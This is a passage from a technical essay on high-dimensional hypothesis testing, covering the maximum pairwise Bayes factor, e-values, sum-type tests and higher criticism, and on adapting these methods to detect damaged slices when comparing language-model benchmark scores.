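and the test rejects the global null if this exceeds the threshold. One sufficiently extreme coordinate is therefore enough, whatever the other 4,999 look like.

The idea of taking a maximum comes from *Maximum Pairwise Bayes Factors for Covariance Structure Testing* (2020), which compares pairs of variables. Lee, Lin and Dunson wanted a test that could detect one meaningful difference even when the total of all squared differences was unremarkable. Taking the maximum over more comparisons did not produce more false positives in their theory or simulations, because γ shrinks as *p* grows, so every extra coordinate increases the penalty on all of them.

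### The link to the t statistic

The Bayes factor for each coordinate turns out to be a rescaled version of the ordinary two-sample *t* statistic. The first step is an identity that Lee and colleagues use in the preprint's consistency proof. Write *W* for the within-group sum of squares, *n*₁σ̂²_X + *n*₂σ̂²_Y. Then

*n*σ̂²_Z = *W* + (*n*₁*n*₂/*n*)(X̄ⱼ − Ȳⱼ)².

The total variation is the variation within the groups plus a term for the gap between them. The usual *t* statistic, with a pooled variance, compares the same two quantities:

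*t*ⱼ² = (*n*₁*n*₂/*n*)(X̄ⱼ − Ȳⱼ)² / [*W*/(*n* − 2)].

Dividing the identity by *W* gives *n*σ̂²_Z/*W* = 1 + *t*ⱼ²/(*n* − 2), and therefore

Bⱼ = √(γ/(1 + γ)) · (1 + *t*ⱼ²/(*n* − 2))^(*n*/2).

The right-hand side increases with |*t*ⱼ|, and *n* and γ are the same for every coordinate. The largest Bayes factor therefore always belongs to the coordinate with the largest |*t*|. For a threshold *C*, the test rejects exactly when that largest |*t*| exceeds

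√{ (*n* − 2) [ (*C*√((1 + γ)/γ))^(2/*n*) − 1 ] }.

The mxPBF is a largest-|*t*| test with an unusual way of setting the cut-off. This equivalence relies on every coordinate having the same sample sizes, which holds because, in the model, every observation includes all *p* coordinates. If some coordinates had more data, the largest Bayes factor and the largest |*t*| could occur at different coordinates.

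Lee and colleagues remark that their test needs no separate standardisation step, even when coordinates have very different variances. This follows from the formula, because the *t* statistic already divides each difference by its own noise.

Suppose there are 5,000 coordinates, two groups of 100 observations and a threshold of 10. With α = 2.01, the penalty √(γ/(1 + γ)) is about 1/5,200, so the other factor must exceed 52,000, which happens when |*t*| is above about 4.8. If the coordinates are independent, the family-wise error rate is then about 0.02. The familiar correction that divides 5% by the number of tests would require |*t*| above about 4.5. The two cutoffs are similar because the penalty is close to 1/*p* when α is close to 2 and *p* is larger than *n*, so the method divides each coordinate's evidence by roughly the number of coordinates.

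### The consistency theorem

The main theoretical result is that the mxPBF is consistent. As the samples grow, it converges to zero if the global null is true and diverges to infinity if some coordinate differs by enough. The theorem assumes that log *p* ≤ ε₀*n* for some ε₀ between 0 and 1, and that

α > 2(1 + ε₀) / (1 − 3√(C₁ε₀)),

where C₁ is a constant just above 1. For the second half of the result, at least one coordinate must also satisfy

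(*n*₁*n*₂/*n*²)(μ₁ⱼ − μ₂ⱼ)²/σⱼⱼ ≥ K log(*n* ∨ *p*)/*n*,

with K = [√(2C₁) + √(2C₁ + αC₁{1 + (1 + 8C₁)ε₀})]². Under these conditions the mxPBF shrinks or grows at least as fast as some power of *n* ∨ *p*.

The *t* formula shows why α has to exceed 2. When nothing has changed, the largest of *p* independent *t*² values is roughly 2 log *p*, so in large samples the second factor of the largest Bayes factor is roughly *p*. The penalty is about *p*^(−α/2) when *p* is larger than *n*, and the product of the two tends to zero only if α is above 2. The terms with ε₀ add a safety margin for finite samples.

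That margin makes the test very conservative. With 5,000 coordinates and 200 observations, the smallest possible ε₀ is log(5,000)/200, or 0.043, and the condition gives an α of about 5.5. The test then rejects only if |*t*| exceeds about 7.6. With independent coordinates, the family-wise error rate would be around 5 in a billion, far stricter than necessary. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues used α = 2.01 and described it as satisfying the condition, but it does so only when log *p* is tiny compared with *n*. For 5,000 coordinates, that takes about 3 million observations.

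The condition also gives no usable α when *n* is below about 9 log *p*, which is 77 observations for 5,000 coordinates, because the denominator is then negative. *Bayesian optimal change point detection in high-dimensions* (Kim, Lee and Lin, 2024) uses the same priors and Bayes factor to find when a series of data changes. The method has to search over time as well as over coordinates, and its condition on α is stricter. With 5,000 coordinates and 100 observations on each side of a possible change, no α meets it. The constants in these theorems are clearly not meant as practical settings.

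"Optimal" in the title of Lee and colleagues refers to the rate at which the smallest detectable difference shrinks, which is √(log *p*/*n*) when log(*n* ∨ *p*) is of the same order as log *p*. An earlier result by Cai, Liu and Xia implies that no test can improve on this rate. If the largest difference is below some small constant times √(log *p*/*n*), no test can reliably detect it while its false-alarm rate goes to zero. This lower bound assumes that fewer than about *p*^(1/4) coordinates changed and that the inverse of the covariance matrix is well behaved.

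A rate doesn't specify the constant, so two rate-optimal tests can differ a lot in practice. In the worked case with α = 5.5, the theorem guarantees detection only for a difference of at least about 1.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to an expected |*t*| of 13. The smallest detectable difference depends on the number of coordinates only through a logarithm, so increasing that number from 5,000 to 50,000 raises it by only about 13%.

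The theorem improves on earlier ones by placing no conditions on the correlations between coordinates and allowing any number of coordinates to change. It also treats the true difference as fixed and specifies how large it must be, whereas the corresponding result of Zoh and colleagues treats the difference as a random draw from the prior.

### Choosing α by simulation

Lee and colleagues accept that the theoretical values of α may be too conservative, and in the published version they choose α with a four-step simulation procedure instead.

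1. Estimate one mean vector and one covariance matrix from the two groups combined. If the covariance matrix isn't positive definite, add a small constant to its diagonal.
2. Generate many pairs of data sets from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance. The global null is true in all of them.
3. For each α on a grid such as 0.01, 0.02, …, 15, find the share of simulated pairs whose mxPBF exceeds 10.
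4. Use the smallest α for which this share is at the target, which is 5% in the paper.

The third step takes little computation because changing α only adds a constant to the logarithm of the mxPBF. *R/mean_mxPBF.R*, the code for the change-point version, also selects α this way.

A referee pointed out that the threshold of 10 looked arbitrary. Lee and colleagues reply that it probably matters little, since the false positive rate should stay near 5% whatever the threshold. The *t* formula implies that the threshold affects the cut-off only through rounding on the grid. Tuning α until 5% of the simulated data sets pass puts the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their largest |*t*|, so a different threshold would give a different α but the same cut-off. An evaluator could therefore skip the Bayes factor, simulate the largest |*t*|, and reach the same decision.

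The next table compares four settings, all with 5,000 independent coordinates, two groups of 100 and a threshold of 10. The last column gives the chance of detecting a single coordinate whose means differ by 0.8 standard deviations.

| Setting | Smallest \|*t*\| that rejects | Family-wise error rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (α = 0) | 2.3 | almost 1 | over 99% |
| α = 1.78 (tuned to 5%) | 4.5 | 0.05 | 87% |
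| α = 2.01 (preprint) | 4.8 | 0.02 | 81% |
| α = 5.5 (theorem) | 7.6 | 5 in a billion | 3% |

Even if ten independent coordinates had all changed by this amount, the test with the theorem's α would have only about a 30% chance of detecting at least one of them. With the other settings, it would almost always detect at least one.

The first row matters because gamma = 1 is the default for this test in the SHT package, according to R Documentation's *Two-sample Mean Test with Maximum Pairwise Bayes Factor*. If gamma has the same role there as in the paper, the default removes nearly the whole penalty. About 110 of 5,000 unchanged coordinates would then have a Bayes factor above 10, and the test would reject the global null almost every time.

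The tuned α is below 2, so it violates the theorem's condition at every sample size. The theorem describes a test whose false positive rate goes to zero, but the tuning keeps that rate at 5%. Lee and colleagues say that the simulated false positive rate converges to zero only if the search is limited to values of α that satisfy the theorem, and those values greatly reduce power.

They also admit that nothing in their theory guarantees the 5% rate in a finite sample. One reason for caution is that the estimated covariance matrix, with 5,000 coordinates and 200 observations, has the same 4,802 empty directions that ruled out the joint Bayes factor. The simulation still runs because it doesn't invert the matrix, but the estimates are noisy. Two unrelated coordinates would typically have a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, in the simulated data. Errors this small probably don't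 change the largest |*t*| much. A normal distribution may also describe the real data poorly, and the simulation can't detect that.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the mxPBF "completely ignores the dependence structure of the data". Each Bayes factor uses only one coordinate, so the method is fast and the user doesn't have to specify a prior on thousands of correlations. But it can't use correlations to cancel shared noise, which is how projection methods sometimes gain power. The tuning step partly accounts for dependence, because the simulated data reproduce the estimated correlations.

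The third concerns the priors, which are centred on the observed averages, so the method uses the data twice. The paper justifies this as a way to avoid extra conditions in the proofs and describes such priors as fairly routine. With priors this wide, the exact centre makes little practical difference, but it does affect what the Bayes factor means. When a researcher fixes the priors in advance, a Bayes factor against a true null averages 1, so it can exceed 10 at most one time in ten. This one has an infinite average under the slice null, because Bⱼ multiplied by the density of *t* grows with |*t*|. The excess is so far out in the tail that it hardly affects error rates at ordinary thresholds. Still, an mxPBF of 10 isn't ten-to-one evidence in the usual sense, especially after someone has tuned α to produce a chosen error rate.

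As a possible remedy, Lee and colleagues mention that researchers with two independent data sets could use the first to set the priors and the second to compute the Bayes factor. This would change the formula, and they leave open whether the consistency theorem would still hold.

### Simulations and tumour data

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal data with 100 observations per group and either 100 or 300 coordinates. In the sparse case, which they call rare signals, five coordinates differed, by amounts from 0.2 to 1.5. In the dense case, half of the coordinates differed, by 0.025 to 0.6. They also varied the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix), which has a zero wherever two coordinates are unrelated once all the others are known. They set 1% of its entries to 0.3 in one version and 40% in the other. For each setting, they simulated 500 data sets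 under each hypothesis.

The comparison included two sum-type tests and two versions of Cai, Liu and Xia's maximum-type test, which needs an estimate of the precision matrix. The results for 100 coordinates are below, and those for 300 were similar.

| | Sparse precision matrix | Dense precision matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Five coordinates differ | Maximum-type tests slightly better overall | mxPBF best |
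| Half of the coordinates differ | Sum-type tests slightly better, for differences of 0.1 or more | mxPBF and one version of the Cai, Liu and Xia test better than the sum-type tests |

The results in the left column match what theory predicts. The bottom right result surprised Lee and colleagues, because sum-type tests are supposed to do well when many coordinates differ. Their partial explanation is that these tests lose power as the overall size of the covariances grows, and the dense precision matrices produced much larger covariances. One version of the Cai, Liu and Xia test gave no results with a dense precision matrix because its estimator returned matrices of zeros, which can't happen with a method that doesn't estimate this matrix.

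These rankings come from ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Rescaling a statistic doesn't change its ROC curve, so the mxPBF has the same curve as the largest |*t*|. The simulations are therefore evidence for the largest |*t*|, and the priors and α don't affect the results. In Lee and colleagues' preprint, which used 50 data sets per setting, one version of the Cai, Liu and Xia test was ahead with a dense precision matrix and differences of up to 0.5. The mxPBF is ahead in that setting in the larger published simulation.

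The priors and tuning do matter for the results at a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues report that, with α tuned to a 5% false positive rate and a threshold of 10, the mxPBF had few false alarms and few misses when five coordinates differed by 0.8 or more and the precision matrix was dense. In the same settings, the other tests had either many false alarms or many misses. This is encouraging, but the simulated problems are much easier than a search through thousands of coordinates. Five of the 100 simulated coordinates changed, or 5%, compared with 0.2% in the running example.

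The real-data example uses a well-known dataset of 2,308 genes measured in childhood tumours, 11 of them Burkitt lymphoma and 18 neuroblastoma. The mxPBF was above 10⁸, and the three competing tests all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. With α = 2.01 and 29 samples, a Bayes factor of 10⁸ requires a gene with |*t*| of nearly 12. Every test that Zoh and colleagues had tried on the same tumours also rejected the null. The two cancers differ so much that the data can't show which test is better. The example also falls outside the useful range of the consistency theorem, which would need about 70 samples for this many genes.

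### The covariance version

The same paper has a second test, for whether two groups have the same covariance matrix when their means are equal. For each ordered pair of coordinates, it treats one as a linear function of the other and compares the slope and the leftover variance between the groups. It then keeps the largest Bayes factor, out of about 25 million for 5,000 coordinates. The theorem requires α above 12, but Lee and colleagues found that this made the test miss many differences, so they again tune α by simulation. In their simulations, the test generally beat its competitors when five entries of the covariance matrix changed, while sum-type tests did slightly better when many entries changed and the original matrix was sparse. On 5,000 genes from 52 prostate tumours and 50 normal samples, the mxPBF was above 10³², and all three competing tests also rejected equality.

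## Adapting the Bayes factor to benchmark scores

An evaluator can't apply the mxPBF directly to ordinary benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues designed it for two independent groups of normally distributed vectors, but two models answering the same benchmark don't produce such data. Some of the mismatches only reduce the test's power, while others leave the Bayes factor undefined.

### Where benchmark data don't fit

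The biggest problem is that both models answer the same items, but the mxPBF compares the gap between their average scores with the variation within each model's scores, as if they had answered different items. For the damaged slice, where accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, this unpaired comparison gives a |*t*| of 2.9, while the paired comparison gives 3.8 standard errors. With 5,000 slices and α = 2.01, the slice's Bayes factor is about 0.014, which counts as evidence that the models are equal.

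Tuning α by simulation doesn't fix this, because the simulation also draws two independent groups. In an unchanged slice, the test uses a standard error of 7.1 points instead of 3.2. False alarms become almost impossible, and a slice's accuracy has to fall from 50% to about 20% to pass a cut-off of 4.5. The unpaired form makes more sense when the two models' scores can't be matched item by item. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers unpaired tests for such cases, as when only total accuracies are public.

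Right-or-wrong scores are a smaller problem in most slices, since an average over 100 items is roughly normal. However, if both models get every item right, both sums of squares in the formula are zero and the Bayes factor is 0/0. In most statistical software, one undefined value makes the maximum undefined too. If one model gets everything right and the other gets everything wrong, the factor is infinite. The assumption of equal variances also fails near 100% accuracy, since the variance of a single score is 0.01 at 99% accuracy and 0.17 at 79%.

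The mxPBF also assumes that each observation covers all coordinates, whereas a benchmark item usually belongs to one slice. An evaluator can still compute each slice's factor, which needs only that slice's data. But the tuning step needs a covariance matrix across slices. To estimate one, the evaluator would have to pair items arbitrarily, such as the third chemistry item with the third history item, and shuffling the items would change every correlation.

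When slices differ in size, the one with the largest Bayes factor may not have the largest |*t*|. Before the penalty, a slice with 20 items per model and a |*t*| of 4.5 has a factor of about 5,100, while a slice with 500 items per model and a |*t*| of 4.3 has one of about 9,700. This order makes sense because large *t* values are more common in small samples, but it means that a single cut-off for |*t*| no longer describes the test. The "max drop" test of Kübler and colleagues fits benchmark data better. It standardises each task's share of losses by that task's own number of flips, takes the largest result, and simulates coin tosses to estimate how large that result would be by chance.

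### Where the original form fits

Repeated training runs can produce suitable data. Suppose a researcher trains ten models with one recipe and ten with another, then scores all twenty on 5,000 slices. Each run yields a complete vector of slice scores, and the averages are roughly normal. The runs can share test items because they are independent once the items are fixed. The conclusion then applies to the two recipes on this benchmark.

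With only twenty vectors, though, the largest |*t*| has to exceed about 6.1 to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. A slice's average would need to move by roughly 2.7 times the standard deviation between runs to have an even chance of detection. The design also needs repeated runs for both the base and fine-tuned models, so one base checkpoint isn't enough.

Repeated evaluations of two fixed checkpoints also fit if each evaluation scores every item. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, use such runs to compare models on a fixed benchmark. They warn that different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache, the state of a provider's system or a source of randomness in the grading. A reader can't tell from a finished table of scores whether the runs shared any of these.

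No published study appears to have used the mxPBF on language-model evaluations. Researchers have applied Bayesian tests to model scores, but usually to answer a different question. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark for software engineering text, compares models over 20 tasks with a Bayesian signed-rank test, which estimates the probabilities that one model is better, that the other is better, and that the two are practically equivalent. A test of the general pattern across tasks would be unlikely to detect ten damaged slices among 5,000.

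### A Bayes factor for flips

The natural replacement keeps the idea of one Bayes factor per slice but computes it from the flips. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the slice null is *q* = 1/2, where *q* is the probability that a flip is a loss. The null gives any particular sequence of flips a probability of 1/2^(*b*+*c*). Under the alternative, the simplest prior makes every value of *q* between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the probability of the same sequence is

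∫ *q*^*b* (1 − *q*)^*c* d*q* = 1 / [(*b* + *c* + 1) · C(*b*+*c*, *b*)],

where C(*b*+*c*, *b*) is the number of ways to arrange the losses among the flips. The Bayes factor is the ratio,

B = 2^(*b*+*c*) / [(*b* + *c* + 1) · C(*b*+*c*, *b*)].

With 28 flips, the uniform prior gives every number of losses from 0 to 28 the same probability, 1/29 or 3.4%. A fair coin gives exactly 24 losses with probability 0.0076%, which is 452 times smaller.

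| Losses | Gains | Bayes factor | Contribution to an average over 5,000 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0 | 93 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 4 | 452 | 0.09 |
| 18 | 0 | 13,800 | 2.8 |
| 34 | 4 | 95,000 | 19 |
| 48 | 8 | 890,000 | 178 |

A slice without flips gets a factor of exactly 1, so the 0/0 problem disappears. Balanced flips give a factor below 1, which is mild evidence that the models are equal. An evaluator who decides in advance to look only for damage can spread the prior only over values of *q* above one half. For a 24-to-4 split, this almost doubles the factor, to 904.

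Because the slice null fixes *q* at a single value, the factor is also an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain that a Bayes factor always has this property when the null is a single distribution, but not in general when the null covers many. Conditioning on the number of flips reduces the slice null to a single distribution. Vovk and Wang also give a formula that turns any p-value into an e-value. Applied to the damaged slice's p-value of 0.00018, it gives about 75, one sixth of the factor computed directly from the flips.

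All of this assumes that the coin-toss model holds within the slice. Suppose a slice's only flips are eight items about one passage, and these items always flip together. The factor is then always 2⁸/9, or about 28, so its expected value is about 28 instead of 1 even if the passage is equally likely to favour either model.

Uneven differences between items are less of a threat. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Gao and colleagues found two models with clear advantages on different items and an average gap of only 0.008. In their simulations, tests that treated items as an identically distributed stream could raise false alarms in such cases. Their own method avoids this by betting on each block of items in proportion to its share of the benchmark. The flip-based factor already weights items equally, since for a given *q* every loss multiplies it by 2*q* and every gain by 2(1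 − *q*). If the items flip independently, the expected product is

∏ (1 + (2*q* − 1)*d*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the probability of a loss on item *i* minus the probability of a gain. When the *d*ᵢ add up to zero, this product can't exceed 1, so the factor is still an e-value.

### Maximum or average

Keeping the largest factor and comparing it with 10, as the mxPBF does, would produce false positives here. Among 4,990 unchanged slices with ten flips each, about ten would have all their flips in the same direction by chance, giving each a factor of 93. The mxPBF avoids this by using very wide priors, which penalise every coordinate. The flip-based factor has no such penalty, so the combining rule must include one.

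Averaging the 5,000 slices' Bayes factors gives the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that one slice, chosen uniformly at random, has changed. If only slice *j* changed and the slices are independent, the probability of all the data is the probability under the global null multiplied by B*ⱼ*. Giving each slice an equal chance of being the changed one then produces the average of these factors.

When slices are dependent, the average loses that meaning but is still an e-value, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on correlations. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Rejecting the global null when the average reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% under any dependence between slices, provided the statistical model for each slice is right.

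Dividing the maximum by 5,000 gives it the same guarantee, but the result is never larger than the average. More generally, Vovk and Wang prove that no rule that treats all e-values alike and is valid under any dependence can give a result that is both above 1 and larger than the average.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. Ten factors of 452 add only 0.9 to an average over 5,000 slices. The unchanged slices add about 1, so the total is about 1.9, far below 20. A single slice would need about 34 losses against 4 gains to raise the average to 20, compared with 30 losses for the exact test at the family-wise cut-off.

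Real splits would vary around 24 to 4, which helps both methods. If the items in the ten damaged slices flip independently at the stated rates, the average reaches 20 in roughly 60% of benchmarks, usually because one slice has a lopsided split such as 29 to 2. The smallest exact p-value passes the family-wise cut-off in roughly 90% of benchmarks. The family-wise correction also works under any dependence, so it looks like the better choice for a single test on a fixed set of items.

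Averaging raw Bayes factors doesn't help much with dense differences either, because the average depends mostly on the largest ones. In the paper that introduced the maximum, Lee and colleagues suggest that an average or sum may be preferable when there are many weak signals. But in one of Vovk and Wang's simulations, where each of 1,000 observations carried a little evidence against the null, the average had very little power, while multiplying the e-values worked well. Multiplication requires independence or something close to it, and it fails badly for sparse differences because thousands of unchanged slices each pull the product down.

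E-values have an advantage when an evaluator wants to collect more data after seeing the first results. Suppose the average is 1.9 and the evaluator writes 100 new items for each of the ten most suspicious slices. If one of these slices is damaged and continues at the same rate, it reaches 48 losses and 8 gains, which is enough on its own to raise the average to 178. The 5% guarantee still holds, as long as each new flip in an unchanged slice is equally likely to be a loss or a gain given everything seen so far. An ordinary p-value loses its guarantee if the evaluator keeps adding items until the result looks significant.

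Researchers have only recently begun to use this for AI systems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports finding no earlier e-value framework for targeted, adaptive audits. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) come closer to the paired comparison in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. They score each prompt +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and collect human labels until they can call the update better, worse or within a tolerance. The probability of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when labelling stops. They test the average change over all prompts, so an update that damages ten small slices could still fall within the tolerance.

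### Why the original mxPBF lacks this guarantee

Dividing the original mxPBF by 5,000 wouldn't turn it into an e-value, because its priors are centred on the observed averages. Priors chosen after seeing the data can concentrate probability on the result that occurred, instead of having to spread it over other possible results.

An evaluator who sees 24 losses and 4 gains among 28 flips and then sets *q* to 24/28 gets a factor of 2,765 instead of 452. Doing this for every slice with ten flips gives an expected factor of 4.66 under the null, but an e-value's expected value under the null can be at most 1. The excess is finite because ten flips can split in only eleven ways. The averages in the normal model are unbounded, which is why the original factor has an infinite expected value.

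Fixing the priors in advance might not be enough. Under the original null, the two means are equal, but their common value and the variance are unknown, so the null covers many distributions. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, note that a Bayes factor is usually not an e-value when both hypotheses cover many distributions. Its expected value is then at most 1 only on average over the prior for the null, which a sceptic has no reason to accept.

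### Priors on how many slices changed, and by how much

A plain average assumes that exactly one slice changed. An evaluator who expects more can give each slice a prior probability π of having changed, independently of the others. The overall Bayes factor is then

∏ (1 − π + πB*ⱼ*).

In the running example, the choice of π matters a great deal if the flips in the unchanged slices behave like fair coin tosses.

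| Expected number of changed slices | π | Overall Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.002 | about 530 |
| 100 | 0.02 | about 900,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |

The same ten damaged slices that leave the average at 1.9 give overwhelming evidence in the middle two rows. The evaluator must fix π beforehand, but can hedge by averaging the Bayes factors in the four rows, since this average is always at least a quarter of the largest one.

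These products are e-values only if the slices are independent. If two slices always split the same way, the same chance result enters the product twice, and the product's expected value rises above 1. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (2016) argues that Bayesian correction for many tests works through the prior probabilities, which don't have to change when the tests are correlated. This is true when the analysis models the correlations, but the argument doesn't apply to a product of separate slice factors, which leaves them out.

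The Bayes factor also depends on the prior for the size of the change. For a split of 24 to 4, the largest factor that any prior symmetric between losses and gains can give is about 1,380, and the uniform prior gives about a third of that. A prior that puts 95% of its weight on *q* between 0.4 and 0.6, which would suit an evaluator expecting slight changes, gives a factor of only about 4. A poorly chosen prior reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, provided the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data.

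The prior can be learned from the benchmark itself. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) proposes using each test to help estimate the prior for all the others, with a correction for the part that comes from its own data. In simulations with one to ten tests, the bias from using the data twice shrank as the number of tests grew. The method looks less promising for sparse differences. With 4,990 unchanged slices out of 5,000, the learned prior would be concentrated near *q* = 1/2, so it would give little weight to changes like those in the ten damaged slices. Flips from earlier fine-tuning runs, restricted to slices already known to have changed, would probably be a better basis for the prior.

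## Sums, maxima and higher criticism

A Bayesian test of the global null needs a prior for how many slices changed and by how much. Frequentist tests need only a measure of change in each slice and a rule for combining the measures. For a slice with *b* losses and *c* gains, a convenient measure is

z = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*),

which is roughly a standard normal variable if the slice null is true and there are enough flips. For the damaged slice it is 20/√28, or 3.8. The calculations that follow assume independent slices. Correlation between slices can change the error rates of some of these tests a lot.

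### Adding up squared differences

In a plain average, gains in some slices cancel losses in others. Sum-type tests prevent this by squaring each difference before adding. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, proposed the original version for two groups of vectors. They dropped the inverse covariance matrix, which is what makes the classical test break down with thousands of coordinates, and used

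M = ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖² − (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) tr(S).

The first term is the squared distance between the two group averages. Noise makes this distance positive even if the true means are equal, so the second term subtracts the average contribution of noise (tr(S) is the sum of the estimated variances). Under the global null, M divided by its estimated standard deviation is approximately standard normal, so a 5% test rejects when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

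The theory behind this test requires the number of coordinates to grow no faster than the sample size. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, traced the restriction to the products of each observation with itself, which contain noise but no information about the difference. Their statistic leaves those products out:

T = Σ_{i≠j} XᵢᵀXⱼ / [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1)] + Σ_{i≠j} YᵢᵀYⱼ / [*n*₂(*n*₂ − 1)] − 2 Σ XᵢᵀYⱼ / (*n*₁*n*₂).

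The statistic's expected value is exactly ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², so it needs no bias correction. It is approximately normal after standardisation for any number of coordinates, as long as a few directions don't dominate the total variance.

The same trick works on flips. Suppose an evaluator scores each item in a slice +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for a tie, and adds up the products of all ordered pairs of different items. The result is (*b* − *c*)² − (*b* + *c*), which averages zero under the slice null. Dividing by the number of flips gives z² − 1, so with *N* slices the sum-type statistic is

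Q = Σ (zⱼ² − 1) / √(2*N*),

and its null distribution is again roughly standard normal. For 5,000 slices, the denominator is 100.

Chen and Qin also give a formula for power. In terms of slices, if the true change in slice *j* is τⱼ standard errors, the power of a 5% test is about

Φ(−1.645 + Σ τⱼ² / √(2*N*)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Each damaged slice contributes 3.8², or about 14, so the ten together raise Q by about 1.4. The power is therefore about 0.4. That is better than the one in seven for a test on the overall average, but still poor. The evaluator would need about 18 such slices for 80% power. Unchanged slices also dilute the evidence: if the benchmark had 50,000 slices and the same ten were damaged, Q would rise by only 0.45.

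The result depends on how the test weights the slices. In an unweighted sum of squared differences, a slice with a 30% flip rate adds nine times as much variance as one with a 10% rate. Dividing each squared difference by the variance of the difference, as z² does, gives every slice the same influence. Srivastava and Du use this scaling in their version for vectors.

He, Xu and Zhou (2025), in *A Bayes-Motivated Quadratic-Form Test for High-Dimensional Mean Testing*, use an intermediate weighting. They start from a Bayes factor for the whole vector, which depends on the data through one quadratic form, and keep only the diagonal of that form's matrix. Each squared difference then gets the weight 1/(variance + *k*), where the constant *k* comes from the prior. They subtract the expected noise from the weighted sum, divide by the standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution.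 This is an ordinary sum-type test that retains only *k* from the Bayesian derivation.

The main advantage of He and colleagues' test seems to be in very small samples. With five observations per group and 160 or 200 coordinates, its false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% level was 5.3% to 5.7%, because it includes corrections for small samples. The rates for five competing tests ranged from 5.8% to 8.8%. When a few of the 200 coordinates were much noisier than the rest, the new test had a power of 74%, compared with 44% for Chen and Qin's test. With equal variances, Chen and Qin's test had slightly more power, at 85% compared with 81%.

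He and colleagues conclude that their test detects both sparse and dense differences, but even their sparsest simulations changed 10% of the coordinates, which would be 500 slices in the running example rather than ten. Their default of *k* = 1 also wouldn't suit raw flip data. The variance of the score difference on one item is about 0.1, so *k* would be much larger than the variance and make all the weights nearly equal.

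### Using only the largest difference

The Bonferroni test of the global null compares the smallest p-value with the family-wise cut-off of 0.00001 (a |z| of 4.42). With 5,000 independent slices and continuous p-values, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5000, or 4.9%, so dividing 5% by the number of slices makes the test only slightly conservative.

Each damaged slice in the running example has only about a one in five chance of crossing the Bonferroni threshold. But the test rejects the global null if any slice crosses it, and the chance that at least one of the ten damaged slices does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Bonferroni's reputation for low power comes from its use in identifying which slices changed, and it is much better at detecting that at least one did.

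The maximum-type test of Cai, Liu and Xia, for two groups of vectors, uses a theoretical limit to set the cut-off. The statistic is

M = (*n*₁*n*₂/*n*) maxⱼ [Ω̂(X̄ − Ȳ)]ⱼ² / ω̂ⱼⱼ,

where Ω̂ is an estimate of the precision matrix and ω̂ⱼⱼ is its *j*-th diagonal entry. Multiplying by Ω̂ uses the correlations between coordinates to make a sparse difference stand out. If the coordinates are independent, there is nothing to gain from this, and M reduces to the largest squared z. Under the global null, M − 2 log *N* + log log *N* converges to an extreme-value distribution,

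P(M − 2 log *N* + log log *N* ≤ *x*) → exp(−e^(−*x*/2)/√π).

For 5,000 coordinates, this gives a 5% cut-off of |z| = 4.44, almost the same as Bonferroni's. The tuned mxPBF of Lee and colleagues is also nearly the same test when there are thousands of independent coordinates and the samples are reasonably large.

Dense differences reverse the ranking. Suppose 500 slices each get worse by one standard error, about 3.2 points. The sum of squares rises by 5 of its standard deviations, so the sum-type test almost always rejects. A slice shifted by one standard error has only a 0.03% chance of exceeding the Bonferroni threshold of 4.42, so Bonferroni rejects about 18% of the time, and some of those rejections come from unchanged slices. Because all 500 slices move in the same direction, the overall average does even better than the sum of squares, shifting by about 7 standard errors. The sum of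 squares is more useful when some slices improve and others get worse.

### Higher criticism

At the 5% level, an evaluator expects 250 false alarms, give or take about 15, so ten real changes are hard to notice in the count. At a cut-off of 0.0002, the evaluator expects one false alarm, give or take one, and ten more alarms would be obvious. The best cut-off depends on how many slices changed and by how much, which nobody knows beforehand, so higher criticism tries every cut-off.

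John Tukey's original version used a single one. It compares the fraction of tests significant at 5% with the expected 5%:

√*N* (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

For the young scientist with 11 significant results out of 250, the score is −0.43, which is no evidence of anything. Donoho and Jin replaced 5% with a variable cut-off and took the largest score. If π₍₁₎ ≤ π₍₂₎ ≤ … are the sorted p-values, the statistic is

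HC\* = max over *i* ≤ α₀*N* of √*N* (*i*/*N* − π₍ᵢ₎) / √(π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎)),

where α₀ is often ½. In their simulations with 5,000 independent tests, HC\* exceeded 4.73 in 5% of null data sets. Solving the formula for that critical value shows what it takes to reject.

| Number of p-values | All must be below about | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000008 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.15 |
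| 5 | 0.00016 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 26 |

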